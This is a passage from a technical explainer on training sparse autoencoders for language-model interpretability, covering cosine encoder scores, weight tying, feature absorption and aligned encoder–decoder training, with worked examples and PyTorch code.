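so a latent can score highly because its encoder vector is long, because the input is long, or because the two point the same way. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, argue that only the direction should count for much. They train SAEs on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. In most recent models, a step called RMSNorm divides this vector by its root-mean-square size before a layer reads it, which discards its length. An inner product still rewards long inputs.

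Their score fixes the encoder vectors at length 1 and lets training decide how much the input's length should matter. With $\bar{x} = x - b^{dec}$,

$$s_i(x) = \gamma\,\|\bar{x}\|^{p}\cos(e_i, \bar{x}) + b_i$$

Both the scale $\gamma$ and the exponent $p$ are learned. At $p = 1$ this is $\gamma$ times the inner product of the input with a unit-length encoder vector. At $p = 0$ the input's length has no effect. Ignoring $\gamma$ and the bias, an input of length 10 with a cosine of 0.3 scores 3 at $p = 1$, and an input of length 2 with a cosine of 0.9 scores 1.8, so the less aligned input scores higher. At $p = 0.26$ the scores are about 0.55 and 1.08.

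Naihin and Stambler tested two versions on layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with BatchTopK, 65,536 latents and 500 million training tokens. One uses the same scale $\gamma$ and exponent $p$ for all latents. The other gives each latent its own scale and exponent, written as a shared base plus an offset. The exponents started at 0 and could have reached 1, but the shared exponent settled at 0.26. The individual exponents averaged 0.08, and none exceeded 0.5.

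The main measure was sparse probing, which checks how well a simple classifier can recognise a labelled concept from a few latents. Using only the best latent, average accuracy over eight datasets rose from 0.667 for the ordinary score to 0.808 with a shared exponent and 0.813 with individual ones. This gap is far larger than the variation across three training seeds, which was at most 0.013. Explained variance was 0.77 in all three cases. But individual latents were no easier to interpret. In each SAE, a language model's descriptions predicted the firing of about a fifth of the latents.

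#### What happens when encoder lengths drift

The score can fail without the length constraint. When Naihin and Stambler normalised the input on layer 27 but let the encoder lengths vary, about 93% of latents died within 50 million tokens. They attribute this to competition under BatchTopK, where latents whose encoder vectors happen to grow long are selected on most tokens and the others get no gradient. This is the TopK asymmetry from the toy example, with encoder length determining which latents are used.

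In one exception, each latent had its own learned scale but the exponent was shared, and free encoder lengths left only 0.4% of latents dead. This complicates the explanation, because a separate scale lets each latent outscore its neighbours just as a free length does. Unit length also restricts very little in the version with individual scales, since $\gamma_i$ can have the same effect as $\|e_i\|$, so the benefit there must come from how training proceeds.

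Fixing encoder vectors to unit length restricts the SAE when all latents share one scale. The toy SAE's encoder vectors have lengths 1.25, 1.25 and 1, and each gives an alignment score of 1. Shortening the first from (1, −0.75) to (0.8, −0.6) reduces its response to its own decoder direction from 1 to 0.8. A shared scale of 1.25 corrects latents 1 and 2 but makes latent 3 respond 25% too strongly. Encoder vectors that tilt by different amounts to avoid responding to neighbouring latents' decoder directions need different lengths or different scales.

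Dropping the scale altogether fails because the reconstructions are too short. A cosine can't exceed 1, so 80 active latents with unit-length decoder vectors can add up to a length of at most 80, while inputs at layer 27 have an average length of about 407. In a short run, Naihin and Stambler's plain cosine score left 97% of latents dead and explained under 1% of the variance.

#### Which length matters

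Naihin and Stambler also trained SAEs that keep the ordinary inner product but fix the encoder vectors at length 1, to separate the effect of encoder length from that of input length. They used TopK and AbsTopK. AbsTopK keeps the $k$ values with the largest absolute value, so its activations can be negative.

| Selection | Encoder | Dead latents | Probing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Inner product | 91.7% | 0.731 |
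| TopK | Inner product, unit length | 80.5% | 0.645 |
| TopK | Cosine score | 6.1% | 0.802 |
| AbsTopK | Inner product | 92.4% | 0.690 |
| AbsTopK | Inner product, unit length | 0.0% | 0.668 |
| AbsTopK | Cosine score | 6.2% | 0.827 |

They conclude that encoder length drives latent death and input length drives probing accuracy. The AbsTopK results fit this well. But under TopK, unit length revived few latents, and probing accuracy fell by almost nine points. Fixing the encoder length alone did not improve probing in either case.

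Absolute accuracies in this work also vary between experiments. At 50 million tokens, with BatchTopK and nominally the same settings, the ordinary SAE scores 0.530 in one comparison, 0.694 in another and 0.731 in a third. Using the cosine score improves accuracy by 7 to 12 points in all three comparisons, so the advantage looks real but its size is uncertain.

#### Why the score helps, and where it doesn't

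Naihin and Stambler's explanation is that the ordinary SAE uses most of its dictionary for latents that detect long input vectors. They matched latents across the two dictionaries by firing pattern and decoder direction. Of the ordinary SAE's activations on unmatched latents, 86% fell on the quarter of tokens with the longest input vectors. Restricting both SAEs to matched latents cut the probing gap from 14.9 points to 2.0, so they attribute about 87% of the gap to features that only the cosine SAE learns.

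Another experiment suggests that, at least in this shorter run, most of the gain came instead from how the encoder scores the input. The score was swapped in trained SAEs without changing the learned directions. Switching the ordinary SAE to the cosine score raised its probing accuracy from 0.694 to 0.763, almost the same as the 0.766 of the SAE trained with that score. Switching the cosine SAE to an inner product lowered its accuracy to 0.698. If the ordinary SAE had never learned the relevant features, a new score shouldn't have recovered them. Someone with an existing SAE might therefore improve detection without retraining, but reconstruction suffered, with explained variance falling from 0.709 to 0.599.

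The gain also depends on the task and the model. Language detection improved from 0.644 to 0.992 with individual exponents, while sorting Amazon reviews by product category barely changed. On sentiment, individual exponents did worse than the ordinary score (0.880 against 0.915), but the shared exponent did better (0.924). On Gemma 2 2B, the average gain was only 3.4 points.

The cosine score's advantage disappeared in deep layers of Pythia 2.8B, Pythia 6.9B and Falcon-7B, which use LayerNorm instead of RMSNorm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries before rescaling, and Naihin and Stambler suggest that this lets some information about length through. They haven't tested this idea, and one objection is that multiplying the input by a positive number leaves LayerNorm's output essentially unchanged, just as with RMSNorm. If the cosine score succeeded only because it discards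 length, it should work in these layers too.

### Lengths leave the angle free

When both vectors of a latent have length 1, its alignment score is the cosine of the angle between them, which can be anything from −1 to 1. Recall the two perpendicular features that always appear together, and the two latents that each detect one and write the other. With inputs of the form $(t, t)$ and zero biases, that swapped pair compares with a matched pair as follows:

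| Pair | Latent | Encoder vector | Decoder vector | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Matched | 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Swapped | 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Swapped | 2 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |

Every vector has length 1. On the input (3, 3), all the activations are 3 and both pairs reconstruct the input perfectly. The L1 penalty is the same for both, and so is the penalty weighted by decoder length. The cosine score is also the same, because both pairs have the same encoder vectors. But in the swapped pair, each latent's encoder and decoder vectors are orthogonal, so steering with the latent that detects the first feature adds the second.

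The pairs give different outputs only on inputs that contain one feature without the other. Given (3, 0), the matched pair still reconstructs the input perfectly, while the swapped pair returns (0, 3), with a squared error of 18. If such inputs are rare in the training data, training does little to correct the swapped pair.

Each latent on Pythia 160M has 1,537 free parameters. Fixing the length of its decoder vector removes one, and fixing the length of its encoder vector removes another. Brzozowski and Chung train with the length-weighted penalty throughout and also require that $e_i \cdot d_i = 1$. The swapped pair does not meet this requirement.

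## Making the encoder the transpose of the decoder

Weight tying removes the freedom in the angle by giving each latent a single vector for both jobs. The encoder vector $e_i$ equals the decoder vector $d_i$ throughout training, or in matrix form

$$W^{enc} = (W^{dec})^\top$$

This excludes the swapped pair, in which each latent detects one feature and writes the other.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used tying in some of the first SAEs for language models. They worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia 70M and Pythia 410M, with

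$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^\top f$$

where every row of $M$ has length 1. They gave three reasons for tying. They expected the direction that detects a feature to be the same as the direction that defines it, or very similar. Storing one matrix instead of two halves the memory. And with one vector per latent, nobody has to decide whether the encoder or the decoder vector is the real direction.

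A tied latent has $n$ weights and one bias, so on Pythia 160M it has 769 parameters instead of 1,537. A dictionary of 16,384 latents shrinks from about 25 million parameters to 12.6 million. Computation stays about the same because the SAE still multiplies by the matrix twice.

In PyTorch, with a trainable $m \times n$ matrix `W`:

```python
M = W / W.norm(dim=1, keepdim=True)
f = torch.relu(x @ M.T + b_enc)
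x_hat = f @ M + b_dec
```

PyTorch adds the gradients from both uses of `M`. Since the division happens inside the forward pass, changing the length of a row of `W` doesn't affect the loss. The gradient therefore has no component parallel to the row, and the projection step from the previous section is unnecessary.

Tying breaks the scale symmetry by itself, because lengthening the decoder vector also lengthens the encoder vector. But with a suitable bias, longer vectors can still lower the L1 penalty. Suppose a feature always appears at strength 2 along a unit direction $u$. A tied latent with the vector $u$ and no bias fires at 2. A tied latent with the vector $2u$ and a bias of −3 fires at 4 − 3 = 1 and adds $2u$, so it reconstructs the input just as well for half the penalty. This longer latent reconstructs the input poorly when the strength varies. At strength 3, it fires at 6 − 3 =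 3 and adds $6u$ instead of $3u$. Cunningham and colleagues fixed the lengths so that training couldn't lower the penalty by lengthening the vectors. With unit length, every latent has an alignment score and a cosine of exactly 1.

Their tied SAEs found directions that scored higher on automated interpretability than neurons, random directions and two classical decompositions, although the advantage almost disappeared by the last layer. Replacing the layer 2 activations of Pythia 70M with the SAE's imperfect reconstructions raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

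Cunningham and colleagues saw no loss of performance from tying the weights on the residual stream, but some loss on activations from the MLP, the feed-forward block inside each layer. Many of the MLP latents died, and in a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to interpret. Separate encoder and decoder matrices kept more of them active.

### Overlapping decoder vectors and crosstalk

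Bricken and colleagues also worked on MLP activations and left the weights untied. They found that latents with similar decoder vectors had encoder vectors that pointed further apart, which prevented crosstalk, where one latent's feature triggers the other. For example, three latents represented different kinds of base64, a way of writing binary data as text. Their decoder vectors were similar, but their encoder vectors tilted away from each other and so distinguished the three kinds.

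Latents 1 and 2 of the toy SAE show the effect. Their decoder vectors are $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, which have a cosine of 0.6. The offset encoder vectors are $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$, and the tied encoder vectors are $d_1$ and $d_2$. The table gives the activations of both latents and the squared error.

| Input | Offset, no bias | Tied, no bias | Tied, bias −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
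| $d_1$ | 1 and 0; error 0 | 1 and 0.6; error 0.36 | 0.4 and 0; error 0.36 |
| $3d_1$ | 3 and 0; error 0 | 3 and 1.8; error 3.24 | 2.4 and 1.2; error 0.94 |
| $d_1 + d_2$ | 1 and 1; error 0 | 1.6 and 1.6; error 1.15 | 1 and 1; error 0 |

With tied weights and no bias, latent 2 activates at 0.6 on an input that contains only the first direction. A bias of −0.6 removes this crosstalk, but it also cuts latent 1's correct activation from 1 to 0.4. If the input is three times as strong, the crosstalk triples and the bias no longer cancels it. The offset encoder works at every strength because it subtracts an amount proportional to the neighbouring direction's strength.

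TopK helps with part of this. With $k = 1$, the tied SAE keeps the right latent whenever only one direction is present, because a unit vector's inner product with itself is larger than with any other unit vector. The SAE then reconstructs the input perfectly at any strength. But on $d_1 + d_2$ with $k = 2$, both activations are still 1.6 instead of 1.

Bricken and colleagues connect the offsets to the slower search that the encoder replaces. A multi-step search could find $d_1$ in the input, subtract it, and then look for $d_2$ in what remains. A linear encoder has no second step, so the encoder vector has to include the subtraction. On this account, tying removes the weights that perform this subtraction. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) likewise treats a latent as a pair of vectors with complementary roles.

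### Absorption produces the same asymmetry

Offset encoders may also reflect a flaw in the SAE's latents. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE latent for Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It fired on most such words but not on "short". Another latent fired on "short", and its decoder vector contained a little of the "starts with S" direction. This second latent's cosine with that direction was only about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the direction to the reconstruction.

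They use the term absorption for when a general latent stops firing where a more specific latent fires, because the specific latent now includes the general direction. To check that the direction mattered to the model, they first removed the "short" latent's contribution, which affected the model's ability to spell the word by far more than removing any other latent's. When they took the "starts with S" direction out of the "short" latent first, removing the latent no longer had a significant effect.

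Absorption happens because it makes the code sparser. Let $f_1$ be a general feature and $f_2$ a specific one that never appears without it, as "short" never appears without "starts with S". Assume the two directions are perpendicular and have length 1. Chanin and colleagues write the weights with a number $\delta$ between 0 (no absorption) and 1 (full absorption):

| Latent | Encoder vector | Decoder vector | Activation on $f_1$ | Activation on $f_1 + f_2$ |
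|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ | 1 | $1 - \delta$ |
| Specific | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ | 0 | 1 |

On $f_1$, only the general latent fires, and it writes $f_1$. On both features together, the reconstruction is

$$(1 - \delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

so it is perfect for every $\delta$. If $f_1$ appears alone with probability $q$ and together with $f_2$ with probability $p$, the average sum of activations is

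$$q + (2 - \delta)\,p$$

This falls as $\delta$ rises, so the L1 penalty favours full absorption. With $q = 0.20$ and $p = 0.05$, it falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

Part of that saving comes from decoder length, since $f_2 + \delta f_1$ gets longer as $\delta$ grows. If we fix the decoder vectors at length 1, the specific latent fires at $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$ instead of 1. Full absorption then brings the average to 0.27, so the incentive is smaller but still present.

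#### Why the weights can't settle the question

The toy SAE fits this pattern exactly. With $f_1 = (1, 0)$, $f_2 = (0, 1)$ and $\delta = 0.75$, the encoder vectors are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1), and the decoder vectors are (1, 0) and (0.75, 1). Rescaling the specific latent so that its decoder vector has unit length gives an encoder vector of (0, 1.25) and a decoder vector of (0.6, 0.8), which are the weights of latent 2.

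The same weights can therefore be interpreted in two ways. If (0.6, 0.8) is a real feature that overlaps with (1, 0), the offset encoders correctly separate two similar features. If the real features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), latent 2 has absorbed part of the first one. The offset encoder is right for its dictionary in both cases, but the dictionary itself is right only in the first. The alignment scores can't be used to distinguish the cases, since both scores are 1 whatever $\delta$ is.

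This weakens the case for untying. Bricken and colleagues showed that training finds offset encoders and that these reduce crosstalk, but absorption would produce the same result. Neel Nanda took a median cosine of 0.5 as evidence against tying, but absorption could also explain that.

To tell the readings apart, we need an independent way to know when the general concept is present. Chanin and colleagues chose first letters for this reason. They trained linear classifiers to recognise each letter from the model's activations, then looked for words that the classifiers got right but on which the SAE's letter latents did not activate. They counted a case as absorption only if a single other latent was clearly responsible for the model's information about the letter. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and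 sparser SAEs. This shows that absorption is common but not that it accounts for most offset encoders, and Chanin and colleagues note that the asymmetry could have other causes.

### Toy experiments with tied weights

Tying excludes the absorption weights above because it requires $f_1 - \delta f_2 = f_1$, which holds only if $\delta = 0$. A tied latent with the vector $f_1$ has the same inner product with $f_1$ and with $f_1 + f_2$, so it can't fire on one but not the other.

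Chanin tested this in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a blog post on SAEs trained on artificial data with known features. The first experiments use four perpendicular features of length 1 in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. Feature 0 is present in 25% of the inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 are present in 5% each. When the features appear independently, an ordinary untied SAE recovers all four.

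Chanin then let feature 1 appear only when feature 0 was also present, keeping feature 1's overall rate at 5%. The untied SAE absorbed feature 0. When both features were present, only one latent fired, with an activation of 1.42, close to the $\sqrt{2}$ that the formula gives for full absorption with a unit-length decoder vector. Features 2 and 3 were unaffected.

Absorption also appeared in less tidy versions of the data:

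- **Varying strength:** when feature 0's strength varied around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its latent sometimes fired weakly alongside the absorbing latent. It fired at 0.20 when the feature's strength was 1, at 0.10 when it was 0.9, and not at all when it was 0.75. The absorbing latent writes the two features in a fixed ratio, so the general latent has to make up the difference.
- **Imperfect co-occurrence:** when feature 1 appeared without feature 0 in 5% of its occurrences, the general latent still fired on the combination, at 0.61 instead of 1. With an L1 coefficient four times as large, it stopped firing there.

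With tied weights, the SAE recovered all the features despite the co-occurrence. The next experiment used ten features in nine dimensions, so they could no longer all be perpendicular. The cosine similarity between any two features was about 0.1 or −0.1. Feature 0 appeared 25% of the time and the others 5%, with feature 1 again appearing only alongside feature 0. The untied SAE still showed absorption, and the tied one still recovered every feature. But the tied SAE's reconstruction error was no longer zero because, as in the worked example above, overlapping features cause crosstalk in a tied SAE, and a bias that suppresses the crosstalk also weakens the correct activations.

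#### How far the toy result goes

Chanin considers an overlap of 0.1 with every other feature more than we would expect in a real language model, but these experiments leave out the case that motivated untying, in which a few features are very similar to each other, like the three kinds of base64. One commenter said that toy models often have too much symmetry and too little complexity for untied weights to be useful. Chanin asked in the comments for examples of features that an untied SAE represents better than a tied one, and two real features with a cosine similarity of 0.6 would be one such example.

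Tying doesn't rule out every kind of absorption either. Consider a tied SAE with no biases and the vectors

$$\frac{f_1 - f_2}{\sqrt{2}} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{f_1 + f_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

On $f_1$, both latents fire at 0.71, and their contributions add up to $f_1$. On $f_1 + f_2$, only the second fires, at 1.41, and the reconstruction is again perfect. The first latent does not fire whenever the specific feature, $f_2$, is present, as in absorption, and neither latent matches a feature.

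The average sum of activations is $\sqrt{2}\,(q + p)$ for this rotated pair and $q + 2p$ for the true features. At Chanin's firing rates, the rotated pair has 0.35 and the true features have 0.30, so the penalty is lower for the true features. The rotated pair has the lower penalty when the specific feature is present in more than about 41% of the general feature's appearances. At 50%, for example, the rotated pair has 0.35 and the true features have 0.375. Training might still settle on the true features, because rotating them slightly towards the other pair raises the penalty at first. A single word like "short" is also far below the 41% threshold, since it is a tiny share of the words that start with S. But the toy experiments only tested a share of 20%, so they don't show that tying prevents absorption in general.

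#### The objection about sparsity

Another commenter called untied weights a "weird hack" that SAEs need, because real SAEs become much less sparse without it. The latents of untied SAEs are also mostly interpretable and useful, which would be odd if their sparsity were only an artifact. The same commenter suggested that tied and untied encoders might both be the wrong way to infer sparse features.

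Chanin agreed that tied SAEs would probably be less sparse, but questioned whether that was bad. A language model surely represents some common properties, such as whether a word is a noun, and a latent that tracked one of them faithfully would fire often. If extra sparsity comes from absorption, it makes the latents less reliable.

I think Chanin is right that sparsity is only a proxy, but that alone doesn't justify tying. Crosstalk also makes a code less sparse, by adding false activations. In the worked example, tying makes latent 2 fire on an input that contains only the first direction. A drop in sparsity after tying could therefore mean fewer missed detections, more false ones, or both.

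### The cost in language models

Brzozowski and Chung compared tied and untied SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 8 of Pythia 160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Tying reduced the number of dead latents on both models but worsened reconstruction. Because they compared SAEs at similar L0, any loss of sparsity from tying would appear as higher reconstruction error.

The result on dead latents is the opposite of what Cunningham and colleagues saw on MLP activations, where untying kept more latents alive. Both of the newer SAEs were trained on the residual stream, so the location may matter. Tying may have reduced deaths because a tied latent's encoder and decoder vectors can't be unrelated, so its output is at least partly in the direction that made it fire. But tying can't revive a latent that has already died, because it still gets no gradient.

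The worse reconstruction also seems to conflict with the earlier finding that tying did no harm on the residual stream. Dictionary size could explain the difference. Cunningham and colleagues' main interpretability comparison used dictionaries with two latents per dimension, whereas 16,384 latents are about 21 per dimension on Pythia 160M and seven on Gemma 2 2B. With more latents per dimension, more decoder vectors overlap, and the overlapping ones need offset encoders.

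Brzozowski and Chung didn't measure absorption in this comparison, so it shows a drawback of tying but not whether tying produces latents with fewer gaps. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which uses SAEs to measure superposition, ties the weights so that each feature is a single direction, despite a possible loss of reconstruction. It mentions protection against absorption as a further benefit.

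Tying also only makes sense when the SAE reconstructs its own input. If it takes activations from one layer and predicts those of another, the encoder and decoder vectors belong to different spaces, and there is no reason for them to match.

### Tying only at the start

Chanin suggests two ways to keep some of the benefit with smaller drawbacks. One is a loss term that pulls the encoder and decoder vectors together but allows small differences. The other is to train a tied SAE first and then train the encoder separately. If the decoder stays frozen in the second stage, the encoder can learn to cancel crosstalk, while the specific latent's decoder vector can't take over the general direction. Chanin had not tried either method.

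Tied initialisation, a weaker compromise, is already common. Gao and colleagues combine it with an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. In a test on GPT-2 Small with 2 million latents, these two measures accounted for most of the reduction in dead latents. In another test, with 128,000 latents, tied initialisation substantially reduced the reconstruction error.

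Making the encoder the transpose of the decoder probably helps because it avoids the suspected cause of the ultralow density cluster, which is that some latents write a useless vector when they fire, so training suppresses them. When a latent's encoder and decoder vectors are parallel, the vector it writes points partly towards the input, so the latent may be useful from the first step.

The starting length of the encoder matters too. In its January 2025 recipe, Anthropic draws each decoder weight at random between $-1/\sqrt{n}$ and $1/\sqrt{n}$, and sets

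$$W^{enc} = \frac{n}{m}\,(W^{dec})^\top$$

The factor $n/m$ keeps the first reconstructions from being far too large when many latents fire. Anthropic sets the initial biases so that about 10,000 latents fire on each input, which it thinks is important for avoiding dead latents. A decoder vector drawn this way has an average squared length of 1/3, so the average initial alignment score is $n/(3m)$. For 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B, that is about 0.012, even though every cosine is 1. A latent whose weights never change during training would keep roughly these values.

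Tied initialisation doesn't keep the encoder and decoder tied during training. In O'Neill and colleagues' SAE, the mean cosine similarity between encoder and decoder vectors was 0.57. The sparsity penalty can still favour absorption because the two sets of vectors can change independently.

### When weight penalties lead to a transpose

The encoder can also become the transpose of the decoder without anyone imposing it. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, proved this for autoencoders with no ReLU and no more latents than input dimensions. The loss is the reconstruction error plus an L2 penalty on each matrix:

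$$\|X - W^{dec}W^{enc}X\|^2 + \lambda\left(\|W^{enc}\|^2 + \|W^{dec}\|^2\right)$$

Here the columns of $X$ are the inputs with their mean subtracted, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The theorem is that $W^{enc} = (W^{dec})^\top$ at every critical point, meaning every setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero.

In the simplest case, with one dimension and one latent, the encoder is a number $w_1$, the decoder is a number $w_2$, and the reconstruction of $x$ is $w_2 w_1 x$. Without a penalty, any pair with $w_1 w_2 = 1$ reconstructs $x$ perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (100, 0.01). The sums of squares for these pairs are 2, 4.25 and about 10,000, so a penalty on the squares favours equal weights. The penalty also shrinks the product, and for $x^2 = 4$ and $\lambda = 1$, the best solutions have $w_1 = w_2$ and $w_1 w_2 = 0.75$.

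For matrices, Kunin and colleagues set the gradients for the encoder and the decoder to zero and subtract the transpose of one from the other. The result is

$$\left(W^{enc} - (W^{dec})^\top\right)(C + \lambda I) = 0, \qquad C = (I - W^{dec}W^{enc})XX^\top$$

They show that $C$ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues at such a point. Adding $\lambda I$ makes all the eigenvalues positive, so $C + \lambda I$ is invertible and the difference in the first bracket must be zero.

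In an experiment with 20-dimensional data and ten latents, the encoder and the transposed decoder converged during training under this penalty, but not under the plain loss or a penalty on the product $W^{dec}W^{enc}$. Kunin and colleagues suggest that one might as well tie the matrices from the start.

That suggestion doesn't carry over directly to SAEs. A linear autoencoder with no more latents than dimensions can use perpendicular decoder vectors, so it has no crosstalk to cancel. An SAE has far more latents than dimensions, so some of its decoder vectors must overlap. In a ReLU SAE with the length-weighted penalty, adding an L2 penalty on each latent's encoder and decoder vectors still favours equal lengths, because rescaling a latent changes nothing else in the loss, but it doesn't force the vectors to be parallel. When the two vectors of latent 1 in the toy SAE have equal lengths, their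 squared lengths add up to 2.5, compared with 2 for a tied latent with the same alignment score. A small penalty therefore leaves most of the tilt in place if the tilt prevents enough crosstalk, while a large penalty removes more of the tilt and also shrinks the weights. In the linear case, directions in which the data varies too little for the chosen $\lambda$ vanish from both matrices, which resembles the collapsed latents that Jedryszek and Crook found in their penalised TopK SAE.

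## Fixing the encoder–decoder inner product at one

Aligned training, which Brzozowski and Chung introduced in May 2026, keeps separate encoder and decoder vectors for each latent but fixes their inner product (the alignment score) at exactly 1 throughout training. On Pythia 160M, this removes only one of a latent's 1,537 free parameters, while weight tying removes 768.

The value of 1 comes from the model with one latent and no biases, in which perfect reconstruction forces the alignment score to be 1. More than one encoder vector satisfies this condition. Suppose the decoder vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the only input is (1.2, 1.6), which is twice the decoder vector, so the latent has to fire at 2. The tied encoder vector (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.72 + 1.28 = 2. Latent 2 of the toy SAE has the encoder vector (0, 1.25), which also gives 1.25 × 1.6 = 2. The two encoder vectors give different activations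 only on other inputs, and in aligned training the choice between them depends on the data.

### Moving a free vector onto a hyperplane

A latent has a decoder vector $u$ and an encoder vector $v$. In two dimensions, the vectors $v$ that satisfy $u \cdot v = 1$ form a line perpendicular to $u$. For $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, this line is $0.6v_1 + 0.8v_2 = 1$, which passes through both encoder vectors above. In $n$ dimensions, the vectors form a hyperplane, a flat set with $n - 1$ dimensions, again perpendicular to $u$.

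An ordinary gradient step on $v$ would usually leave the hyperplane. Brzozowski and Chung therefore train an unconstrained vector $z$ and compute $v$ from it by adding a multiple of the decoder vector:

$$v = z + \alpha u$$

To find $\alpha$, substitute this into the constraint. That gives $u \cdot z + \alpha\|u\|^2 = 1$, so

$$\alpha = \frac{1 - u \cdot z}{\|u\|^2}$$

Because $u$ is perpendicular to the hyperplane, $v$ is the point on the hyperplane closest to $z$.

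Take $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $z = (1, 0)$. Then $u \cdot z = 0.6$ and $\|u\|^2 = 1$, so $\alpha = 0.4$ and

$$v = (1, 0) + 0.4 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.24, 0.32)$$

The inner product is 0.6 × 1.24 + 0.8 × 0.32 = 0.744 + 0.256 = 1, as required.

Rearranging the formula separates what the constraint fixes from what training can change:

$$v = \frac{u}{\|u\|^2} + \left(z - \frac{u \cdot z}{\|u\|^2}\,u\right)$$

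The first term is the shortest vector on the hyperplane, and its inner product with the decoder vector is 1. The bracket is the part of $z$ orthogonal to $u$, so it adds nothing to the inner product but tilts the encoder vector away from the decoder vector. In the example, the two terms are (0.6, 0.8) and (0.64, −0.48). If $z$ is a multiple of $u$, including zero, the bracket is zero and the encoder vector is parallel to the decoder vector.

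### The gradients

In an ordinary SAE, backpropagation produces a gradient $g_v$ for the encoder vector $v$ and a gradient $g_u$ for the decoder vector $u$. Here $v$ depends on both $z$ and $u$, so by the chain rule $g_v$ contributes to the gradients for both.

Changing $z$ by a small amount changes $v$ by the same amount minus the part along $u$. The gradient for $z$ is therefore the part of $g_v$ orthogonal to $u$:

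$$\nabla_z \mathcal{L} = g_v - \frac{u \cdot g_v}{\|u\|^2}\,u$$

Changing $u$ by a small $du$ changes $v$ by $\alpha\,du + u\,d\alpha$, where $d\alpha = -(v + \alpha u) \cdot du / \|u\|^2$. Taking the inner product with $g_v$ and collecting terms gives

$$\nabla_u \mathcal{L} = g_u + \alpha\,\nabla_z \mathcal{L} - \frac{u \cdot g_v}{\|u\|^2}\,v$$

Continuing the example, let $g_v = (2, 1)$. Then $u \cdot g_v = 2$, and $z$ receives the gradient (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The decoder vector receives 0.4 × (0.8, −0.6) − 2 × (1.24, 0.32) = (−2.16, −0.88) in addition to its usual gradient $g_u$.

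The last term of $\nabla_u \mathcal{L}$ handles changes that $z$ can't make. Suppose the loss would fall if the encoder vector grew along $u$, so that $u \cdot g_v$ is negative. In an ordinary SAE, gradient descent would lengthen the encoder vector directly. In aligned training, it subtracts a multiple of $v$ from $u$, which shortens the decoder vector. The formula for $v$ then lengthens the encoder vector to keep the product at 1.

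Because of the middle term, two runs can start with identical latents and still train differently. Adding a multiple of $u$ to $z$ doesn't change $v$, so $z = (1, 0)$ and $z = (1.6, 0.8)$ describe the same SAE. But $\alpha$ is 0.4 for the first and −0.6 for the second, so the decoder vector's extra gradient changes from (−2.16, −0.88) to (−2.96, −0.28).

Like weight tying, aligned training can't revive a dead latent, because $z$ and $u$ receive no gradient while the latent is inactive. The formula also doesn't stop a live latent's bias from falling so low that the latent no longer activates. The claim that aligned training prevents latents from dying therefore needs experimental evidence.

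#### Why the projection belongs in the forward pass

An alternative would be to train $v$ directly and move it back onto the hyperplane after every update. Methods before *Weight Normalization* (Salimans and Kingma, 2016) controlled vector lengths in this way, by updating a weight vector and then normalising it. Salimans and Kingma instead computed the weight vector from a free vector and a separate length and trained those two directly, which sped up convergence in their experiments.

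With Adam, computing $v$ inside the forward pass also avoids the problem described earlier for unit-length decoder vectors, where an update could turn the vector the wrong way. The gradient for $z$ is (0.8, −0.6), so with a learning rate of 0.01, Adam's first step changes $z$ by (−0.01, 0.01). The next forward pass removes the part of this step along $u$. If we hold $u$ fixed, $v$ moves by (−0.0112, 0.0084), which is directly downhill along the line. In any number of dimensions, Adam's first step on $z$ has a downhill component, and removing the part along $u$ doesn't affect it.

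Aligned training lacks one benefit of weight normalisation. In weight normalisation, the gradient is orthogonal to the free vector, so every plain gradient step makes that vector longer and later steps turn it less. Salimans and Kingma credit this with making training robust to the choice of learning rate. In aligned training, the gradient is orthogonal to $u$, while $z$ can point in any direction, so a step can make $z$ longer or shorter and this adjustment doesn't occur.

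### Writing the training step

Let `A` be an $m \times n$ matrix with one free vector $z$ per row, and let `W_dec` hold the decoder vectors as columns. In PyTorch, the encoder is

```python
def aligned_encoder(A, W_dec):
    U = W_dec.T
    dot = (A * U).sum(dim=1, keepdim=True)
    sq = (U * U).sum(dim=1, keepdim=True)
    return A + (1 - dot) / sq * U
```

and a training step for a ReLU SAE is

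```python
W_enc = aligned_encoder(A, W_dec)
f = torch.relu(x @ W_enc.T + b_enc)
x_hat = f @ W_dec.T + b_dec
error = ((x - x_hat) ** 2).sum(dim=1).mean()
penalty = (f * W_dec.norm(dim=0)).sum(dim=1).mean()
loss = error + lam * penalty
optimizer.zero_grad()
loss.backward()
optimizer.step()
```

The optimiser trains `A`, `W_dec`, `b_enc` and `b_dec`, and the code recomputes the encoder matrix at every step. PyTorch's *Parametrizations Tutorial* describes this pattern, in which a function transforms a free parameter before the network uses it. PyTorch must differentiate through the function here. If we detach `W_dec` inside it, the decoder's gradient loses its two extra terms.

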